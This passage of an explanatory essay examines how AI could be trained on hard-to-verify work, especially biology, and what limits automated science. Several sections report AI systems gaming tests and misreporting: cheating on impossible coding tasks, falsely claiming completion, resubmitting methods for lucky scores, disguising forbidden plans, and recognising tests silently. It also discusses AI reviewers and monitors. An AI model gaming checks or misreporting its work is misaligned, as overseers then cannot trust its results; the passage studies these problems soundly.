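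Experts may also disagree about what would count as a right answer. Neuroscientists can measure thousands of genes in every cell of a brain sample and still argue over whether two groups of neurons are different cell types or one type in two states. More data might not settle this, because they partly disagree about what "type" means.

A single discovery can combine several of these difficulties. Wing's *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify* quotes an interview in which Dario Amodei names "some fundamental scientific discovery like CRISPR" among the tasks that are hard to verify. Part of that discovery was easy to check, because a biochemist can mix the cutting protein with its guide molecule and some DNA, and see within a day whether the protein cut in the right place. But when researchers reported odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, nobody had a test for whether the sequences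 were worth studying, and it took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool.

### Five checks compared

The table compares checks from software, mathematics, AI research and medicine. The costs and delays are rough orders of magnitude for typical cases. A unit test runs one small piece of a program and compares the result with the expected one.

| Check | Cost | Delay | Noise | How well it tracks what matters |
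|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit test | Less than a cent | Seconds | Almost none | Well for the behaviour it covers, and not at all for the rest of the program |
| Mathematical proof in a proof assistant | Cents | Seconds to minutes | Almost none | Almost perfectly for whether the proof is valid, and not at all for whether the theorem is interesting |
| Small AI training experiment | A few dollars to thousands | Minutes to days | Moderate, because results vary with the random starting point | Fairly well for small models, less reliably for large ones |
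| Cell assay | Tens to thousands of dollars | Days to weeks | High | Weakly for patients |
| Clinical outcome | Millions of dollars or more for a trial | Months to many years | High for each patient, so trials need many patients | Very well |

Medical researchers have to trade speed against relevance. Patient recovery is almost exactly what doctors care about, but measuring it is far too slow and expensive to score thousands of attempts. A cell assay is fast enough to learn from, but a model trained only to kill tumour cells in a dish might recommend a substance like bleach, which would also harm the patient.

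Mathematicians mostly avoid this trade-off when they prove theorems, because the easy check, running a formal proof through a proof assistant, is also the right one. But someone still has to translate the question correctly into the proof assistant's language, because the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Results in some parts of biology are easier to check than this comparison suggests. Reis-Filho and Chang put protein design near the software end of the range, because it has fast assays and five decades of experimentally determined protein structures. Wei points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing for it, for instance by writing an answer key. Structural biologists in effect spent those decades writing one for protein shapes. Research on whole organisms and patients has nothing comparable yet.

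Better reasoning can't fully make up for a missing experimental result. Reis-Filho and Chang asked two teams of AI agents to revisit 20 important decisions by drug companies, using only the evidence available at the time. The agents sometimes chose better than the companies had, but in other cases they repeated the original mistake because nobody had yet done the experiment that would have exposed it.

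### Tasks that take months

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, expects a smaller gap between easily checked fields and the rest. AI 2027 is a 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. Lifland raised this objection in the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, a critique of the scenario. The critic's follow-up, *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, treats his objection as one of the main points of disagreement.

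Tests can score the result of a programming task that takes a person a few hours. The result of a task that takes months may also be testable, but the AI system will have made thousands of decisions along the way, and a single score at the end gives little information about which ones were good. To train the system well, the developer would have to score intermediate steps, such as a design chosen in the second week, and those can be as hard to judge as work in fields with no tests. Long projects also tend to have vaguer goals. Lifland therefore expects AI to automate coding "not that much before other fuzzier skills", though he is less sure how far this applies to mathematics.

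*Benchmarking real work* supports his factual claims about software. It calls a task fuzzy if the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether the goal has been achieved, and argues that long software work contains more fuzzy tasks than the benchmarks do. *Tracking difficulty with feature portfolios*, the second part of the same series, adds that if people choose a benchmark's tasks by length and end up with mostly tidy ones, the benchmark will make AI systems look better at long work than they are.

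Greenblatt's experiments are evidence against Lifland's objection, because they show that some long tasks have intermediate steps that are easy to check. His agents did months of useful work on projects where they could test one piece at a time. *Rethinking verifiability* argues more generally that an agent can build its own checks for parts of a problem while it works. The objection is therefore too strong for a project like copying an existing program, where the original shows what every part should do. It still seems right for projects where a bad early decision doesn't fail any test until much later.

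Greenblatt thinks that little of the work researchers at AI companies now do both takes few resources to check and requires few new ideas. Writing a faster version of a precisely specified experiment qualifies, and so does trying out prompts when a good benchmark exists that takes few resources to run. Speeding up a full-scale training run doesn't qualify, because confirming that the change did no harm requires a run that uses a lot of compute. He is unsure whether building environments for reinforcement learning qualifies, because it is hard to tell whether an environment is any good. If it doesn't, then some of the work that makes AI training easier to score is itself hard to check.

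Small experiments are less expensive, but their results may not hold for large models. In the discussion of *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, one participant suggested that AI systems could quickly train very small models, discover many improvements, and then combine them in one or two large training runs. Another participant replied that this might improve some aspects of the models but miss other important ones. For example, a trick that helps a small model use its limited memory efficiently may do nothing for a model with memory to spare. Researchers must therefore rely partly on judgement to decide which small-scale results to trust.

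Choosing what to work on also takes judgement, and a small amount of work that AI can't speed up can limit the speed of the whole project, a rule known in computer engineering as Amdahl's law. The critic imagines that AI research consists of 200 activities and that AI barely helps with ten of them. If those ten make up 1% of the work, research can go at most 100 times faster. If choosing directions and interpreting large experiments made up 10%, the limit would be ten times. The critic allows that AI systems could raise the limit by choosing better experiments, but that is one of the hardest skills to check.

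If Lifland's objection is right, the expected lag in skill is shorter, mainly because AI would fully automate AI research later, but biology would be no faster to check. In a six-month project, an AI researcher can run thousands of small tests, even if the most important decisions have to wait for a large training run. A biologist who needs the result of each two-week assay to plan the next one will get 13 results in that time.

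## How AI could be trained and tested on work that is hard to evaluate

Developers can still train AI on biology when the result they care about is slow, noisy or disputed, but they have to use a substitute, such as a small step that a program can check, an old experiment with a known outcome, or the opinion of an expert or another model. Any substitute misses some errors that the real result would have exposed. The harm from those errors depends largely on whether anyone runs the real experiment afterwards.

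### Splitting a project into checkable steps

Programs can't check whether an AI system has understood a tumour, but they can check many of the calculations that go into understanding one. Kenny Workman (2026), in *Verifiable Environments for AI in Biology*, suggests that data analysis could give biology agents checkable tasks, as runnable code does for software agents. Workman co-founded LatchBio, which builds tests for AI agents and data tools for biologists.

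One checkable step is differential expression analysis, which compares two groups of cells and lists the genes more active in one of them. Another is analyzing a Perturb-seq experiment, in which biologists disable different genes in different cells and read each cell's RNA (the copies it makes of its active genes) to see how the other genes responded.

To make a task, Workman's team stops a real project partway, saves the data and asks an AI agent to do the next step. The agent might receive measurements from the malignant and healthy parts of a biopsy and return a list of genes that are overactive in the tumour. A short program compares this list with the expected one, ignoring order. The original version of *SpatialBench* (2025) had 146 tasks like this, using data that show where in a tissue each gene is active.

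Such a program can mark a good answer wrong. One task asked the agent to sort some genes into two groups, score cells by those genes' activity, find neighbouring cells within a suitable distance and calculate a correlation. A competent analyst has to decide which genes belong in each group, how to normalise the measurements and how far away a neighbour can be, and any of these choices can change the correlation. The team found many such problems by having scientists attempt the tasks and grade each other's work. After two rounds, it published a verified set of 115 tasks.

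The team also dropped problems it couldn't grade without relying on someone's opinion. That makes the scores trustworthy, but a model trained on the remaining problems gets little practice at the judgement calls the dropped problems required.

A model can also do well on individual steps and still fail at the whole project. If it gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, it gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) therefore describes longer tasks, in which an agent must get from raw measurements to a specified scientific conclusion. In one, it must work out which part of a patient's original tumour spread to the rest of the body. None of the models Workman's team tried could do it.

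Three people needed about a week to build each of these longer tasks, so building a thousand would take one person about 60 years. By contrast, a program can generate a thousand list-sorting problems in seconds. As on any long project, a wrong conclusion doesn't show which step went wrong. The same data can also support several valid conclusions, so an agent that discovers something true but unexpected still fails the task.

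### Predicting the results of past experiments

Biologists have already disabled thousands of genes in various types of cell and recorded what happened. A developer can hide those results from a model, tell it the type of cell and the disabled gene, and ask which other genes became more or less active. The model writes out its reasoning and answer, and a program scores the answer against the measurements.

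*PertMind* (2026) describes a language model trained this way, with rewards for predicting the responses of individual genes and of pathways (groups of genes that work together). The model got better at predicting responses in cell types it hadn't seen in training, and it kept its general language abilities. This suggests that it learned more than a list of results. The researchers suggest that training may have strengthened useful ways of reasoning that the model could already use.

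A model can score well without learning any biology. If disabling a gene changes the activity of only 5% of the others, a model that always answers "no change" will be right 95% of the time. A model can also reach the right answer through a false explanation. *PertReason* (2026) tries to prevent this by rewarding each correct link in the model's causal explanation as well as the correct answer. But if the links are checked against existing knowledge, a model that proposes a new and correct mechanism would lose marks.

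Where no measurements exist, a developer can use a simulation to evaluate a model's predictions. *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026) mentions an earlier system, RBio, whose developers used "virtual cell" models to score its predictions. A simulation can score many predictions quickly, but a model trained on those scores will also learn the simulation's errors.

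Prediction tasks cover only part of a biologist's job, because someone else has already chosen the question. But if a model's predictions were good enough, they could help a biologist choose what to study. She could ask the model about 1,000 genes and test only the 20 most promising.

### Rubrics and expert preferences

A rubric is a written list of things that good work should contain. For the biologist's experiment on drug resistance, it might list cells with the pump gene intact, a check that the edit worked, and the result that would count against the hypothesis. An AI judge reads the plan and awards points for each item, so a model that rarely gets everything right can still benefit from partial credit. The judge can read thousands of plans an hour.

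Workman's team tried grading agents' work on its longer tasks with rubrics, for which experts listed checkpoints that any sensible analysis should pass. But the rubric scores were only loosely correlated with whether the agent reached the correct conclusion, and Workman didn't think the rubrics were ready for use in training. The team could measure that correlation only because its tasks had checkable conclusions, so a developer who used a rubric because there was no other check could not do the same.

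AI judges can also select for a quality, such as novelty, that doesn't reliably improve results. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of other AI models. In two extra runs, they let an agent try a method only if an AI judge rated it novel enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while human researchers' ideas scored 36 and 41 respectively. In a separate audit, the more novel method worked much better against power seeking but worse against sycophancy.

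Experts can often recognise good work without being able to write down what makes it good. A developer can show them pairs of research proposals, ask which is better, and train a model to predict their choices. The model then scores new proposals. This method can require many comparisons. Chen and colleagues note that Meta used over 1.4 million to train its chatbot Llama 2-Chat. If biologists spent ten minutes on each comparison and earned $150 an hour, the rate Chen and colleagues paid their researchers, that many would cost $35 million and take about 120 people a year of full-time work.

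A large AI company could afford that. The bigger problem is that the biologists don't know which proposals would work either. They choose the ones that look promising to them, so a model trained on their choices learns to write proposals that look promising to biologists.

### The effects of an imperfect judge

Suppose a model proposes 100 hypotheses about why tumour cells survive a drug, and five are true. An AI or human judge approves 90% of the true ones and 20% of the false ones. On average, the judge would therefore approve 4.5 true hypotheses and 19 false ones.

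The judge is very useful if a laboratory tests every hypothesis the judge approves. The laboratory runs about 24 tests instead of 100 and misses only one true hypothesis in ten. It needs about five tests for each true hypothesis it finds, down from 20 without the judge.

If nobody tests the hypotheses the judge approves, its approvals are badly misleading, because about four out of five of those hypotheses are false. The judge is right about roughly 80 of the 100 hypotheses, but false hypotheses are so much more common than true ones that even the small share it wrongly approves outnumbers the true ones.

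Suppose the developer trains the model to get high ratings from this judge. Random mistakes would only slow the model's learning, but judges tend to repeat the same mistakes. This one might overrate hypotheses that mention a famous cancer gene and describe a neat chain of causes. The model can learn to write such hypotheses much more easily than it can learn what is true.

After training, the model might still produce five true hypotheses in every 100, but its false ones might be as convincing as its true ones. The judge would then approve 90% of both.

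| | True hypotheses approved | False hypotheses approved | Share of approved hypotheses that are true | Laboratory tests saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 5 | 95 | 5% | None |
| Judge, before training | 4.5 | 19 | 19% | 76.5% |
| Judge, after training | 4.5 | 85.5 | 5% | 10% |

The model's approval rate has risen from 23.5% to 90%, but the model is no better at biology, and the judge has become almost useless as a filter. A developer who looked only at the approval rate would think the training had gone very well.

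A laboratory can discover this if it keeps testing some of the approved hypotheses. Out of 40, about eight would have been true before the training, and only about two afterwards. The developer can then use the failures to retrain the judge, but only as often as test results arrive.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute worry about research in which no such test is available. They argue that training an AI system on human approval removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Some of those may be mistakes no person would make, such as naming a test file in a way that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

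AI systems already sometimes cheat when they can't do what was asked. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can catch most of this today by running the code, but they would have more trouble detecting a false explanation of why a drug failed.

### Waiting for the real outcome

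A developer could also wait for the final outcome before rewarding an AI system. For example, the system would choose a drug target, a company would develop the drug, and years later the system would get a reward if patients recovered. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that such rewards are scarce and slow to arrive. A company that started 20 drug programmes a year would eventually get 20 results a year, but the first might take a decade.

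Old outcomes are quicker to use. A developer can describe a drug programme as it stood in 2015, hide what happened next and ask whether the company should have continued. Reis-Filho and Chang tested AI agents, but did not train them, in roughly this way on 20 past drug decisions. But a model may have already read about the outcome. Carlsmith suggests using events that happened after the model's training data ends, or training a separate model only on older data, which would cost much more. For drug development, the first option might leave only a few months of trial results.

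Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast whether an experiment will work, so that researchers run only the most promising long experiments. Researchers could check the forecasts as results came in, but until then the model would be another imperfect judge.

AI systems might not need to train on long projects, because people don't. Nobody has run hundreds of ten-year drug programmes, yet some people run their first one well, using what they learned from shorter work. People disagree about how well AI systems can do the same.

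### Review by other AI systems

People may be unable to read most of what automated researchers write. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates that 10,000 AI agents working continuously would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading full-time would read about 100 million words a day, or roughly a ten-thousandth of that. They would need other AI systems to choose what they should read.

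Chen and colleagues used AI reviewers at several points. Before an agent could try a method, one reviewer checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another checked that the agent's written description matched the code. Later, reviewers read the full records of 1,601 attempts and confirmed cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it had made training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it had tried to disguise a forbidden plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these.

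Encouragingly, none of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from confirmed cheating. But Claude Opus 4.8 both did the research and reviewed it, so the reviewer may have had the same blind spots as the researcher. The 2.4% also counts only the cheating that the reviewers recognised.

In debate, another form of AI-assisted review, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which one won. The person can know much less than either system. If one system makes a false claim, the other can point to it, and the person has to check only that claim. Carlsmith proposes testing this by planting mistakes in good arguments, choosing people who can't find the mistakes by themselves, and seeing whether they can find them with AI help.

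Carlsmith is unsure how much debate can help. He doubts that a large group of untrained online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory, however many debates they heard. He is more hopeful that experts could evaluate AI research that is only as good as the best human work. Automating a science requires only that level of quality at first.

Bowkis and colleagues think debate has no good way to handle evidence with shared errors. Suppose five safety tests each miss a dangerous AI system 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five will miss it about once in 3,000 cases. If they all fail on the same systems, all five will miss it 20% of the time. The debaters could establish that every test was done properly and still leave the judge unsure which figure is closer to the truth.

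### Relying on skills learned from checkable work

Developers could also train a model on work they can check and rely on it to do well at work they can't. To study this, researchers often use a small AI model as a stand-in for the human supervisor and a larger one as a stand-in for an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. The small model labels the training examples, with some mistakes, and the large model learns from the labels. Researchers then measure how much of the supervisor's weakness the large model has overcome:

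performance gap recovered = (trained large model − small model) / (large model with correct labels − small model)

Suppose the small model scores 60%, and the large model scores 80% when trained on correct labels and 75% when trained on the small model's labels. Training on the small model's labels has then recovered 15 points of the 20-point gap, or 0.75 of it.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave this problem to AI agents. The small model judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and the agents looked for ways to use its judgements to train a model about eight times larger. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000.

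Their methods didn't always work elsewhere. The best one also worked on mathematics and code, but another worked on mathematics and failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, the gain was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough.

The agents also looked for shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right, so they could score well without using the small model's labels. The researchers recognised this as cheating because they had the correct answers. The agents depended on those answers too, because a scoring service used them to calculate how much of the gap each submission had recovered. No such service could exist for a biological question that nobody has answered. A method found using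 known answers might still help with such a question, but the developer would have to trust that it worked there.

### Carlsmith on outputs and processes

Carlsmith distinguishes between evaluating an output and evaluating the process that produced it. In his example, a police investigator believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because of its content and partly because few people could invent such a good story. If the suspect were a superintelligence, the same story would prove almost nothing.

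Scientists rely on both kinds of evaluation too. A biologist reading a colleague's paper looks at the data, but she may also know that the colleague is careful and wants to get the right answer. She knows much less about an AI system's habits and aims, so she needs to check its paper more closely, even if it is no worse than her colleague's.

Rubrics and debate mainly evaluate outputs. To evaluate the process that produces those outputs, developers can study how a model's skills carry over from easier problems to harder ones. If people can check physics problems at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train a model at level 1 and test it at level 2. A good result is some evidence that the model will also do well at level 3. But the model might have learned to give answers that look right to people, in which case it could pass at level 2 and still fail at level 3. Developers can also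 examine the model's internal workings for signs of deception, though current tools for this are limited.

Carlsmith also sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge much of AI capabilities research mainly by whether a number has improved. In what he calls normal science, such as biology and physics, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether the explanation fits the data and what it predicts. He counts mathematics as normal science too, because people can check proofs. In conceptual research, such as philosophy, people can do little more than think and argue, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement.

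Most of the alignment experiments that Carlsmith lists are normal science. In one, researchers trained a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly in unrelated situations. Other researchers can repeat the experiment, change the training data and see what happens. They can do so at computer speed and with full access to the model's internals, whereas a neuroscientist has only limited access to a brain. If Carlsmith is right, AI could automate this part of alignment research before it automates much of biology.

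He expects more trouble with conceptual alignment research, such as deciding what threats a future AI system might pose or whether all the evidence together shows that it is safe. But he doesn't think this work must be automated last. In his view, AI systems are already decent at philosophy, and philosophers don't have to wait for experiments.

One could object that biology needs conceptual thinking too. For example, a biologist may have to realise that her test measures how fast cells grow, not how many die. But Carlsmith classifies ideas as conceptual based on how people can check them, and the biologist can check this one with another experiment. This answer works when an AI system reports a specific problem, but if it reports that her experiment has no problems, she has nothing specific to test.

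Biology and alignment have similar problems with evaluation, which Carlsmith finds somewhat reassuring. Companies want to cure cancer, so they will work on those problems, and alignment researchers can use the solutions. But he warns that the solutions might come too late, because developers might spend most of an intelligence explosion automating AI research and turn to biology only when their systems are much more powerful and more likely to deceive them.

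### How much alignment research AI can already do

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research. Capabilities researchers have scores they can train models against. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to over 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers mostly lack such scores, and Lermen thinks they also face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can ignore, such as what it means for a system to be aligned.

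An alignment score can also mislead because a model that recognises a test of its honesty may behave well only for the test. Mathematics scores don't have this problem, since a model can't pretend to solve an equation that it can't solve. Lermen cites a study of Claude Mythos Preview in which measurements of the model's internal activity suggested that it recognised tests in 29% of transcripts, though it mentioned this in only about 1%.

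This is a good reason to expect alignment research to lag, but it applies to some parts of that research more than others. Lermen mostly compares the easily measured parts of capabilities research with the parts of alignment that are hard to measure. Capabilities research also has parts that are hard to measure, since AI companies can't use a benchmark to decide which ideas to try in a large training run. And some alignment problems do have useful benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an earlier system that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) with little human help.

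Chen and colleagues went further in August 2026 by giving AI agents ten alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks and power seeking. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. It then trained a small AI model for about 30 minutes and received a score. The agents shared their results, so each could build on the others' findings.

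The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the possible improvement the method had achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

A model that improved from 60% to 80% closed half the gap to 100%, which gave a fraction of 0.5. Chen and colleagues combined the fractions with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one benchmark and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

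The best-scoring method for each of the ten failures also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods usually worked in Petri, an audit in which an AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise.

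Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Giving an agent a human idea to start from made no clear difference. But each person had at most eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, while the agents' best score came from about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues accept that this wasn't a direct comparison. However, an agent cost about $4 an hour in model use, so a developer can easily afford to try 150 ideas.

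In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it had raised the early version's Petri score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is closer to what a developer would need, which is for one model to help align its successor. But Claude Sonnet 5 was optimising for the Petri score itself, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

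These results are good evidence against the view that alignment research as a whole must wait for a breakthrough in evaluation. They are much weaker evidence about failures that nobody has learned to measure. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, a qualification missing from the title of the blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements would last through prolonged reinforcement learning on other tasks.

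Anthropic's own tests have already missed serious problems. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic says its audits before release gave no warning of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model can't solve without breaking the rules. Automated researchers could now work on that failure, but only because people found it first.

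Some failures may also take much longer to measure. Chen and colleagues' agents could try so many methods because each took about 30 minutes to train and was quick to test. If a failure appeared only after an AI system had worked on a project for a week, an agent testing one method at a time could make 52 attempts a year, only twice as many as a biologist with a two-week assay.

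## How laboratory experiments limit the speed of automated biology

An AI biologist's ideas have to work in real cells, animals and patients, however well developers train it. According to Business Standard, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that laboratory work will remain the final test for a while and that using AI to automate it is in its "very early innings".

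His chief executive, Amodei, still expects biology to speed up enormously. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicts that powerful AI would compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after developers have built what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Whether he is right depends on how much of biology's slowness comes from a shortage of good ideas and how much comes from work that good ideas can't shorten.

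### Growth and reaction times

Human cells in a dish typically divide about once a day. Suppose a biologist studying drug resistance edits tumour cells and picks out one with the right change. She needs a million copies for her tests, which takes 20 doublings, or about 20 days. A cleverer biologist would have to wait just as long. Bacteria can double in 20 minutes, and biologists use them where they can, but she can't use them to learn how a tumour cell survives a cancer drug.

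Chemical reactions take time too. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang et al., 2025) describes AutoDNA, an autonomous laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Its AI agents changed the chemicals in a process that builds DNA one letter at a time, raising the yield of each step from 93% to 98%. When they then tried a shorter reaction time, the yield fell slightly, so they stopped. The agents had been told to prioritize yield over speed, and a user in more of a hurry might have accepted the loss.

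Short waits add up when each experiment depends on the one before. Synthetic biologists, who redesign organisms, work in cycles of designing, building, testing and learning. According to R&D World's *The self-driving lab*, a single project can need hundreds of these cycles. At a week each, 200 cycles would take almost four years.

### Techniques that biologists rarely repeat

Robots could at least take over the manual work, and they already do some of it. They are very good at moving tiny amounts of liquid between thousands of identical wells. Much of biology is less repetitive. Andrew Carroll recalls on his blog that in the first year of his PhD he bought a fresh coconut at a supermarket and cracked it open in the laboratory because he needed the water for an experiment. He wanted to watch plant cells regrow their walls, and coconut water contains substances that help them recover. Nobody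 had identified all of these substances, and processed coconut water didn't work.

Carroll also froze samples under high pressure, crossed plants and measured fabric dyes. He calls such procedures the long tail of laboratory work. Each is rare, but together they make up most of what scientists do, especially those who work with plants, animals or fungi. He says that if a machine had done all his gene copying, he would simply have spent more time at the microscope.

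Rare techniques are hard to automate partly because setting up a robot takes a long time. In *Scientists Must Leverage, Not Compete with, AI Systems*, Kasat warns that when methods keep changing, weeks of reprogramming can erase any time the robot saves. Suppose the reprogramming takes three working weeks, or 120 hours, and the procedure takes two hours by hand. A scientist would have to repeat the procedure 60 times to break even, and a rare technique may not be needed that often.

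AI could reduce the number of repeats needed to recover the set-up time by writing the robot's instructions. If the set-up took four hours, two repeats would save enough time to make up for it, provided the robot could physically do the job. Carroll expects AI to speed up automation in this way, but only one task at a time, starting with the tasks that laboratories repeat most. He predicts that most laboratory tasks will have to wait until machines can do skilled manual work in general, such as plumbing and car repair. He notes that he is predicting the order of automation and doesn't claim that AI will never automate these tasks.

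Amodei suggests that an AI system could do without robots by telling people which experiments to run, as the head of a laboratory tells graduate students. Those people would still need laboratory skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether advice from AI can make up for a lack of that skill. They randomly assigned 153 novices to attempt a set of laboratory tasks with either AI models from mid-2025 or only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the whole set, a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but again not by enough to rule out chance.

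So the advice did not replace manual skill, at least for beginners using those models. The trial is weaker evidence about automated biology, because an AI system running a laboratory would use trained technicians who already have that skill. The trial could also have missed a modest benefit because so few people finished. Today's models are better, and no comparable trial has tested them.

### Equipment, reagents and unnoticed failures

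An AI system can't use a microscope that isn't connected to a computer. According to Anthropic's *Previewing the Model Hardware Standard* (2026), connecting a laboratory's devices takes weeks or months, because most of them can't communicate with each other and specialists have to write custom software. Anthropic claims its standard cuts this to hours or minutes, but the standard covers only devices with a programmable interface, which excludes much of the equipment on a typical lab bench.

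Setting up an experiment on an autonomous robot is also "surprisingly slow", according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Agentic AI Bot Helps Scientists Speak to Robots, Speed up Experiments* (2026), which describes an AI system that translates scientists' goals into the robot's language. Ginkgo Bioworks' *What is an autonomous lab?* says that many automated systems are underused because engineers built them for only one or two procedures. Ginkgo sells more flexible machines, so it has a reason to emphasise this problem, but it also has long experience of it.

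Experiments also use up reagents, the chemicals and biological materials that go into them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 suggested enzymes that might make protein production cheaper, Ginkgo's staff found that most were not for sale. Making them first would have been a separate project.

A failed step can also go unnoticed. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, contamination, sample mix-ups and gradual drift among the problems of automated biology. A program that crashes usually produces an error message, but a robot that swaps two tubes produces normal-looking measurements for the wrong samples. An AI system that relies on them may plan weeks of further work based on the mistake.

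### Animals and patients

Mice are pregnant for about three weeks, and their young take another six to eight weeks to mature, so a biologist can breed about five generations a year. Producing a mouse with several altered genes may take most of that year, before the experiment even begins. Amodei hopes AI will help scientists learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, but they would first have to check the results from cells against results from animals.

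Trials in people take the longest. Amodei thinks bureaucracy adds unnecessary delay, but he attributes much of the slowness to the drugs' small benefits. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, and doctors need a large trial to distinguish such a small benefit from luck. Suppose half of patients with some cancer survive for a year. By the usual statistical standards, a trial of a drug that raises the survival rate to 55% needs nearly 1,600 patients in each group. If the drug raised it to 80%, about 40 in each group would be enough. An AI system that designed much better drugs would therefore make trials smaller and easier to fill, even without changes to the trial system.

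Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. Covid vaccines based on mRNA (a molecule that carries instructions for making proteins) won approval in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been possible. He thinks medicine could be transformed in 5 to 10 years even with a delay of about a year per drug. OpenAI estimates that it takes 10 to 15 years on average to get from finding a drug's target to approval.

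Covid vaccines could be tested unusually quickly because the virus was spreading so fast that within months enough unvaccinated volunteers had caught it to show that the vaccines worked. Researchers could not show that a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease, even one that works perfectly, until people not taking it had started to lose their memories. They might find an earlier sign of the disease to measure, but they would have to show that changing this sign also protects memory.

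Trials also have to be large enough to detect rare side effects, however well the drug works. If a side effect harms one patient in 1,000, doctors have to treat about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A trial with 40 patients in each group would almost certainly miss it. Regulators could approve the drug anyway and watch for side effects afterwards, as they already do for some serious diseases. But they would have to decide how much risk is acceptable, and better AI could not make the rare cases appear sooner.

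### Amdahl's law

The combined effect of these delays depends on how much of a project they take up. Amdahl's law, which also limits how much AI can speed up AI research, gives the answer as a formula:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

How much AI speeds up a project depends on the share of the project's time that AI speeds up (f) and how many times faster that share becomes (k). Suppose a biologist's project takes 100 days. She spends 50 of them reading, planning and analysing, and 50 waiting for cells. If AI does her part 100 times faster, that part takes half a day and the project takes 50.5 days, so it is only about twice as fast. If her part had taken 90 of the 100 days, the project would take 10.9 days with AI, which is about nine times faster.

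| Share of time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

If AI speeds up only 30% of a project, making that part ten times faster shortens the project nearly as much as making it instantaneous. A biologist and an AI researcher can therefore agree about how clever future AI will be and still disagree about how fast science will go, because they may have different estimates of the share of the work that AI can speed up.

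AI research has slow steps too. The final training run for a leading model can take three months or more. If a developer spends six months preparing for a three-month run, and AI makes the preparation 100 times faster, the whole project still takes slightly over three months, which is only about three times faster. But developers have much more control over the length of a training run than biologists have over how fast a cell divides. They can shorten the run with more chips or better code, and AI systems are already good at making training code faster. Many useful improvements, such as better training after the main run, don't need a new run of that length.

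### Amodei's estimate

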